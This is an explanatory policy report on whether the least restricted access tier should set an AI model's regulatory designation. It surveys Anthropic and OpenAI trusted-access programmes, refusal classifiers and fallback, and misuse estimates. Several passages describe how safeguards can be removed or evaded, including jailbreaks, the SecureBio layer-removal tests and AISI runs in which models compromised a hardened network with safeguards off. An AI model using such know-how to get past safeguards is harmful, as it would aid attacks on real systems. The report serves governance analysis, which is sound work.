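# Whether the least restricted access tier should set an AI model's regulatory designation

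## What are access tiers, and what is a regulatory designation?

An access tier is a version of an AI model, with its own safeguards, that a developer offers to a defined group of users. Most people use only the public tier, which is open to anyone who signs up and refuses or diverts requests for help with things like cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens. Since early 2026, several large developers have also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users, such as security researchers or companies that run critical infrastructure, a version with fewer refusals or extra capabilities. The least restricted tier is the version that refuses least or can do most.

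A regulatory designation is a regulator's decision to place a model in a legal class, such as "systemic risk" or "covered frontier model", that carries duties. When most models came in one version, regulators rarely had to choose which version to examine. Now the same model can look harmless when a regulator tests the public version and alarming when it tests the version for vetted users, so regulators need a legal rule for choosing between them.

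### One set of weights, several versions

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and process users' requests there. They can place other software between users and the weights, and can vary that software by customer. For example, Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

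A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, which makes the refusal behavior part of the model's weights. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. Because it is separate from the model's weights, the developer can switch it off for one account and leave it on for another. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes both layers for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and is used with automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity.

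A flagged request can go to a weaker model instead of being refused, which is known as fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how this works on Fable 5 and 5.1. Flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The classifiers that flag requests also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

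At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The public therefore already has the full model for most work, and the tiers differ in a handful of subjects.

Testers can best see how much each layer contributes by removing the layers one at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, all with the same underlying checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but with different safeguards. One test asked the model to help get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With full production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request to every variant. With the biology classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied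 an updated variant that refused all of them even without the classifiers. A variant with neither layer, which OpenAI has not released, refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the task, so the safeguards had been blocking an ability the underlying model already had.

A developer can therefore make a more permissive tier by switching off classifiers or by training the model further to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI does both, in two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen the public's cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and to do some security tasks better. On OpenAI's internal set of advanced hacking requests, Sol completed 1.5% with public safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak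 Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

So the trained refusals did nearly all the blocking on those requests, and removing the filters made little difference. But the requests were all for offensive work, such as exploit chains and ways around authentication. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the ordinary defensive work that the filters also catch and that Daybreak Blue is meant to allow. OpenAI also states in its help pages that trusted access does not remove all safeguards or all refusals for vetted users.

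### Two senses of "restricted"

The word "restricted" is confusing here because it can describe what a model will do or who may use it. Both senses matter for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research and launched in November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered the model only to a select group of approved customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks. A journalist could fairly call it a restricted model because of these limits on access. In "least restricted tier", however, the word refers to the model's behaviour, and a specialist version like this one is a natural candidate for that tier.

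Usually, the more a version of a model will do, the fewer people may use it. OpenAI's May 2026 arrangement follows this pattern, with three levels of access to GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with two requests, one to write a working exploit for a published software flaw and one to run that exploit against a live target.

| Version | What it did with the requests | Who may use it |
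|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Declined to write the exploit, or the system flagged the chat | Ordinary customers |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Wrote the exploit, declined to run it on a live target | Vetted defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Built a workflow for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service | Defenders of critical infrastructure in a limited preview, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

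The pattern has exceptions. A developer may give vetted customers a new model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and Google with Gemini 4 Argon, so that restricted access is only a stage of the launch. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, neither kind of restriction holds for long. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. The developer also cannot monitor or revoke copies once the weights are released. Tiers in the sense used here therefore require a developer that does not release the weights.

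### Where controlled access came from

The idea is older than the cybersecurity programmes. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, because it feared misuse such as fake news. The following year it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users reach it through an interface. Shevlane (2022) named and theorised the second approach in *Structured Access*. He argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. Access to the tool can be limited, much as a keycard opens only some rooms of a building. In his view, GPT-2's release did not qualify as structured access, because the smaller versions were weaker at everything, not only at dangerous tasks, and OpenAI kept no control over the copies it had given away.

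Shevlane also drew a distinction close to the two senses of "restricted", between "software-level" controls, which the developer builds into the system, and "procedural" ones, which govern how people reach it. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for that purpose. He mentioned in passing that a developer might offer "tiered access for different types of actors".

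Later work on differential access applied this to cybersecurity, with the more active aim of putting defenders ahead of attackers. It proposed openly promoting low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a chosen few. OpenAI began its trusted access pilot in February 2026 on similar reasoning. A request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from an intruder, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which. Anthropic followed in April with *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it had three access tiers for security professionals. Its public models blocked most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

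### What a designation does

Developers set access tiers themselves, whereas a regulatory designation comes from a public authority. Once a model is in the designated class, its developer takes on a set of duties. Depending on the law, the developer may have to test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents, protect the weights against theft, or obtain approval before release.

A company's own risk label is easy to mistake for a regulatory designation. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had "designated" as reaching its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. That threshold belongs to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, and the label has no legal force of its own. OpenAI gave Astra the top rating while limiting the model's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted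 testers, so the rating seems to depend on what the model can do rather than what the average subscriber can use. OpenAI also rates its specialist versions separately, but GPT-5.6-Cyber received the same "High" rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber later received the same "Critical" rating as Astra.

A tier condition is a legal duty attached to one access tier and not to the model as a whole. For example, since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak customers to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. If a regulator required this by law, it would be a tier condition. Such a condition governs how people may use a particular version of the model, but it does not put the model in a regulatory class. A law could impose tier conditions on a model that nobody has designated, or designate a model and leave the terms of access entirely to the developer.

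The choice of tier makes almost no difference when a designation depends on training compute, a common trigger that measures the total arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. All tiers share the same original training run. Switching off a classifier adds nothing to the count, and further training of the kind that produced GPT-5.6-Cyber adds to the total from that shared run.

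Toh and Jain point out another advantage of compute, which is that a regulator can measure it before training starts. But they also call it coarse, and its relationship to capability changes as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount. They would let tests of dangerous capabilities decide the hardest cases. If a law relies on those tests, somebody has to choose which version of the model to test.

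### Four possible rules

At least four rules are available.

- The least-restricted-tier rule designates the model by what its most permissive version can do.
- The public-tier rule designates it by what the public version can do, and attaches added conditions to the other tiers.
- A tier-by-tier rule gives each version its own designation, or none.
- An underlying-model rule looks at what the model can do without safeguards, whatever the developer offers to anyone.

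Suppose a law designates any model that completes at least 50 of 100 attack tasks on a simulated company network. Designation requires outside testing, incident reports and strict protection of the weights. A hypothetical model, Kestrel, completes 3 tasks in its public version, 30 in a version for several thousand vetted defenders, and 80 in a version for forty expert organisations. In the developer's laboratory, with every safeguard off, it completes 90.

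Under the least-restricted-tier rule, Kestrel as a whole is designated because its expert version completes 80 tasks. The duties therefore also apply to the public version, although it completes only three. Under the public-tier rule, Kestrel is not designated because three tasks is far below the threshold, and the regulator instead requires identity checks and usage logs for the defender and expert tiers.

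Under a tier-by-tier rule, only the expert version falls in the designated class. Requirements for outside testing and incident reports can fairly easily be limited to that version. Requirements to protect the weights can't be, at least where the versions differ only in their classifiers, because all the versions run on the same weights file and a thief who copies it gets the model without the classifiers.

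The underlying-model rule designates Kestrel because of the 90. Toh and Jain's proposal is partly similar. It sorts AI systems into three classes of access, which they also call "tiers", though they mean kinds of system and not versions of one model. Under their proposal, a developer's declared purpose cannot lower the class that a system's capability requires. A frontier model sold as a teaching aid would still count as a frontier model.

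Now suppose the developer closes the expert tier. Nothing about the weights has changed, but two of the four results have.

| Rule | All three tiers open | Expert tier closed |
|---|---|---|
| Least restricted tier | Whole model designated | Not designated |
| Public tier | Not designated; conditions on two tiers | Not designated; conditions on one tier |
| Tier by tier | Expert version designated | No version designated |
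| Underlying model | Whole model designated | Whole model designated |

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, especially complicate the public-tier rule. If someone finds one that lets the public version of Kestrel complete 60 tasks, the result depends on whether the official test includes attempts to break the safeguards, which its writers must decide. Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those runs, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks completely.

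If the tiers differ only in safeguards, the underlying-model rule covers at least as much as the least-restricted-tier rule, since a model without safeguards ought to do at least as well as the same model with a few. This may not hold if the tiers also differ in training, because extra training can make a specialist version better than the model it came from. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, although Riley notes that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep work. Suppose Kestrel without safeguards had completed only 45 tasks, and further training had brought the expert version to 80. The least-restricted-tier rule would designate Kestrel and the underlying-model rule would not, unless the law also counted what a developer could add by training the model further.

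## What do the less restricted versions unlock, and for whom?

Whether a specialist version can do more than the model it came from depends on how the developer built it. Developers can switch off the classifiers around an unchanged model, loosen the refusals for an approved account, or train a separate version for specialist work. Anthropic has used the first two methods, and OpenAI has used all three.

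### Three ways to build a permissive tier

Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 by switching off classifiers, as OpenAI did for Daybreak Blue. A developer can make a finer adjustment by leaving the safeguards running but having them block less for a particular customer's account. OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave vetted defenders fewer classifier refusals on GPT-5.5, so they could analyse malware, take compiled programs apart and check whether a patch had fixed a flaw. The safeguards still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into third parties' systems.

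Anthropic made a similar distinction in July for its Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than the Mythos class. It blocked two kinds of cyber work by default. Customers could apply to unlock work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools. That application did not cover ransomware development or mass data theft, which Anthropic considers almost always malicious.

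Developers can also tighten an account's limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the release plan for GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. These accounts get less access than ordinary public accounts, so the public tier isn't always the most restricted.

Training a separate version can make the model more willing, more skilled, or both. Only this method can give a version an ability the general model lacks.

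### Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first restricted model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, had no public counterpart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, reports that in tests the model found and exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that attackers could use the same skill and decided against a general release. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, did not require that decision.

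Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

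Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose strength in security came from its general skill with code, but the partners' contracts allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. For about two months, the model had a restricted tier and no public one. A law that based designation on the public tier would need a provision for such cases, because regulators would have no public version to test.

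### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic used new classifiers to release Mythos-level capabilities to the public in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers covered three areas and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged.

The cybersecurity classifiers covered exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so it rerouted most requests in both subjects. The remaining classifiers targeted distillation, which here means large-scale attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

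Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners who had been using Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a separate programme that would give biology researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber safeguards.

| Requests about | Fable 5, for the public | Mythos 5, for cyberdefenders | Planned access for biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
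| Cybersecurity | Rerouted to Opus 4.8 | Answered | Rerouted |
| Biology and chemistry | Mostly rerouted to Opus 4.8 | Safeguards stay on | Answered |

No single tier is the least restricted. Anthropic has lifted no safeguards in the public tier, those for cyber in the cyberdefenders' tier, and those for biology and chemistry in the biologists' tier. One tier is less restricted than another if safeguards are lifted in all the same areas and at least one more. Both specialist tiers are therefore less restricted than the public one, but they can't be ranked against each other because their safeguards are lifted in different areas.

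A rule based on the least restricted tier could still work if the law set a separate threshold for each danger. The regulator would judge cyber risk by the cyberdefenders' version and biological risk by the biologists' version. But if the law relied on one overall score, the regulator would have to pick one of the two versions or test a combination that Anthropic had not announced for anyone.

### The public version also changes

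Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards on Fable, so the public can now use some of the capabilities it first withheld. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could then get Fable's help with lab results and symptoms, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

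The limits on cybersecurity work changed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public may use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in software but not to write exploits for them. Penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, still goes to an Opus model, as does scanning compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards.

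Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model, with a public version and a version for approved organisations. But the gap between the two versions was wider in June than in November, at least in the range of requests that Anthropic rerouted. Any designation that depends on the public version would need new tests when the developer moves the boundary between the two.

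### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Until October, Anthropic ran two cyber programmes. Glasswing gave its members Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted customers a single level of looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the verification programme into three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. The table shows the terms in early December, from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

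| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detectors, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams that do offensive work | Up to 75 |
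| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that show why Red Team Access is not enough | Up to 25 |

At every access level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also remain on for everyone in the programme. The classifiers may block even permitted work, because Anthropic is still adjusting them.

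"Mythos" therefore no longer names a single tier. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Since October an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription has been able to apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That researcher and a team that tests power grids may both be using Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, so a legal rule that named Mythos 5.2 as the least restricted version would be ambiguous.

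Skill and good intentions do not guarantee admission. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other grounds for refusal, including the chance that someone could divert an organisation's access or that a government could compel the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic directs most such operators to Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for Specialized Access, but Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

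### Results without direct access

Developers can also let people benefit from a permissive version without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one example, Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. From 21 August, business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch. They can't tell Mythos to turn a finding into an exploit. To work on a fix interactively, they use the models they already have.

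Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can keep steering the model toward harm. A fixed interface removes most of that opportunity, so Claude Security customers use a version of Mythos under tight limits without having joined the cyber programme.

The company lets approved customers offer something similar to their own clients, but each service needs separate permission. In October it accepted applications only for managed services, where the customer's staff operate the model and the client gets a finished report. By early December it was also accepting applications for defensive products that clients can use but not direct, though still not for products that let clients prompt the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could build OpenAI's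 models into their security products and services.

Such products make it harder for a regulator to say who belongs to a tier. A product may run on the permissive model while letting its users do much less than an ordinary chat user can. Testing the product as clients use it would show almost nothing of what Mythos can do.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, and by May it had the three levels of access to GPT-5.5 described earlier. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks and tests that still ran into refusals under ordinary trusted access. OpenAI recommended the general model for most security teams.

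In August OpenAI reorganised this access under Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. It intended Daybreak Blue for most defensive work, including finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red was for vulnerability research, confirming that exploits work, and authorised security tests.

The top tier also became more permissive between May and August. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the same set. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to do, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with or without the public filters. Regulators applying a least-restricted-tier rule would therefore have assessed quite different behaviour in May and in August, though OpenAI described both versions as specialist models for vetted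 defenders.

GPT-6 Astra complicated the division between Blue and Red. On 1 September OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and then extend them through Daybreak Blue. By late November, according to OpenAI's help page, this had happened only in part. Blue users got fewer refusals on Astra if their organisation was also approved for Red. Other Blue users got the same safeguards as the public.

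| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
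| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval thus unlocks less on the newest general models than on older ones. In August, Red meant access to specially trained models, but it now also covers looser refusals on general models. GPT-6.2 Astra has at least two tiers, even though all its users choose the same model name. Only customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it, and OpenAI will remove it from its developer interface in February 2027.

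Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, and companies and governments can apply as organisations. In August OpenAI announced that approved individuals could also have Red, but by November it accepted Red applications only from businesses, though a few individuals had access as exceptions. Customers in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

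Even after approval, the model's responses change only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular people or projects and it is turned on for the request. It is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding app. A vetted engineer can therefore use both the standard and the permissive versions from the same account. A law with conditions for each tier would have to apply them to requests as well as to people.

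### Biology programmes

Biology access has opened more slowly than cyber access, partly because legitimate medical research can look dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks work on such toxins also blocks people looking for new medicines.

Anthropic's plan has become more cautious since June, when it spoke of removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. By September it had a Life Sciences Verification Program, under which professionals use Mythos 5.1 with a different set of safeguards written for research and development. All other safeguards stay on. By then Anthropic had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2.

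OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also offers a less restricted version of the company's services. OpenAI admits select institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls. A researcher working alone does not qualify, so the program is closer to Anthropic's Specialized Access than to Daybreak Blue.

### How many people have access?

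The best figures count the organisations in Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* put the programme at about 50 partners in April 2026. In early June Anthropic announced an extension to about 150 more, in over fifteen countries, which would bring the total to about 200.

Growth was uneven after that. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 soon after the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company restored access for a set of US organisations once the US government approved. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it at first, so an organisation that joined Glasswing in June did not necessarily have the newest Mythos model in September.

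The seat limits allow a rough estimate of how many people could have access to the most permissive cyber tier. If 200 organisations each filled 25 seats in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have access. The real number may be far lower, since not every team needs all its seats. Red Team Access allows three times as many people per organisation, and Defense Access has no default limit, so it could grow much larger than either.

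OpenAI's announcements in May, August and September explain who qualifies for trusted access but don't give user totals. Its rules suggest that access narrows in the same way, with Blue open to individuals, Red limited to businesses, and GPT-6 Cyber limited to some of those businesses. But outsiders can't tell whether Red has dozens of users or tens of thousands, which matters to anyone who wants to regulate a tier by its number of users.

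### Fewer refusals or more capability?

A version that refuses less will attempt more tasks, while a more capable version will succeed at more of the tasks it attempts. The two are easy to confuse in test scores because a refusal usually scores the same as a failed attempt.

| Version | What the developer changed | Capability beyond the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Lifted or loosened some safeguards | None, since Fable is the same model |
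| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Loosened refusals for approved accounts | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Switched off the cyber filters | None |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Trained the model mainly to refuse less | Little, by OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trained the model to refuse less and to do certain tasks better | Better at some tasks, worse at others |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Trained the model for vulnerability research | Better at most cyber tasks, according to OpenAI |

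Anthropic's model pairs show how safeguards alone can produce a gap in scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. An older Opus model finished the tasks that Fable's safeguards flagged. On a test of scientific research, where the safeguards had less to flag, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

So "no added capability" is true of the weights, but a customer who moves from Fable to Mythos gets a much stronger model for security work. That move makes no difference under an underlying-model rule, but the added conditions under a public-tier rule would have to cover it.

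GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on a test of finding and writing up vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit-writing test when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on the easier exploit test could come partly from refusing less often, but OpenAI did not report how often each model refused.

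Early access can also add capability. Glasswing members had Mythos Preview when the public had nothing comparable from Anthropic, and Google gave vetted customers Gemini 4 Argon before other users. This advantage shrinks when the developer releases the model more widely, whereas a specially trained version keeps its advantage until a general model matches it. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber on the vulnerability-report test only three months after the specialist model's release.

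## Does the least restricted tier determine how dangerous a model is?

The least-restricted-tier rule is based on the assumption that a model's most permissive version is the best guide to how dangerous the model is. For a single attacker it usually is, because that version will help with more of an attack. But the total harm from a model also depends on how many people use each version, how many of them mean to do damage, and how often the safeguards fail. A few thousand vetted users of a permissive version might cause either more harm or much less than a hundred million users of a well-guarded one.

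### Adding up misuse across tiers

To compare tiers, one can estimate the misuse to expect from each in a year and add the results:

expected misuse = sum over all tiers of (users × hostile share × chance of dangerous help × chance of not being stopped × harm)

The hostile share includes people who want to cause harm and people who have hijacked someone else's account. The chance of dangerous help depends mostly on the tier's safeguards. The chance of not being stopped depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the developer closes the account or the victim notices the attack in time. Harm is the average damage from one successful attack.

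Suppose a model has one public tier and one vetted tier. The numbers here are invented. The last two factors are the same in both tiers, so the comparison depends only on the number of successes.

| | Public tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Hostile or hijacked share | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hostile users | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that such a user gets dangerous help | 1% | 100% |
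| Successes | 10 | 10 |

The two tiers contribute equally because the public tier has 5,000 times as many users, while in the vetted tier the hostile share is 50 times as high and the chance of getting help is 100 times as high (50 × 100 = 5,000). The example uses a higher hostile share for vetted users because a permissive account is more useful to attackers, so they will try harder to get or steal one. Good vetting lowers this share and could bring it below the public tier's.

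Changing one number at a time breaks the tie.

| Change | Public successes | Vetted successes | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Public chance of help falls to 0.1% | 1 | 10 | Vetted |
| Public chance of help rises to 10% | 100 | 10 | Public |
| Public hostile share rises to 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Public |
| Vetted tier grows to 200,000 users | 10 | 100 | Vetted |
| Vetted hostile share falls to 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 1 | Public |
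| Vetted safeguards still block half of hostile users | 10 | 5 | Public |

The last two factors work the same way. If the developer catches half of the vetted attackers before they do damage, the vetted tier's contribution halves. If an attack from the vetted tier does ten times as much damage as one from the public tier, the vetted tier's contribution grows tenfold.

A developer that expands its vetted tier from 20,000 to 200,000 people will probably check each of them less carefully, so the share of hostile users would rise along with the total. Better safeguards on the public tier may also lead attackers to try to steal vetted accounts.

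When a model has a third tier, the least restricted version may not even be the most dangerous of the vetted ones. Suppose 5,000 people have a version that refuses almost nothing, and 50,000 have one that gives a hostile user dangerous help 40% of the time. If 1 in 2,000 users is hostile in both groups, the smaller tier produces about 2.5 successful attempts at misuse and the larger one 10. A regulator who tested only the least restricted version would miss the tier with four times as much misuse.

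The sum can also estimate the effect of closing a tier. In the original example, closing the vetted tier would remove ten successes, but if its ten hostile users moved to the public version, they would add back about 0.1 successes. Removing the public safeguards would raise public successes from 10 to 1,000. In this example, the public safeguards therefore prevent 990 successes, about a hundred times as many as closing the vetted tier would.

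### What models can do without safeguards

The best recent evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model could find and exploit a way in on its own.

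Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models began on a machine that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

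Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

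AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the public tier. The network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one in several ways:

- Automated protection software was running, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation.
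- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, and the goal was narrow. Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

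That last gap matters for the risk sum, which is about hostile people and what they gain from the model. Still, an attacker with the unguarded model would apparently need little money or skill to attack a network like this one. AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can qualify for that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

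The tests also do not measure what any particular vetted tier allows, because OpenAI still restricts some requests from vetted users. "All succeed" in the worked example therefore exaggerates the vetted tier's contribution, though perhaps not by much for the specialist versions, since GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to measuring a real access tier, because the published benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access as OpenAI then planned it. OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test set of 20 serious browser-engine flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that set, where it also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate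 expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

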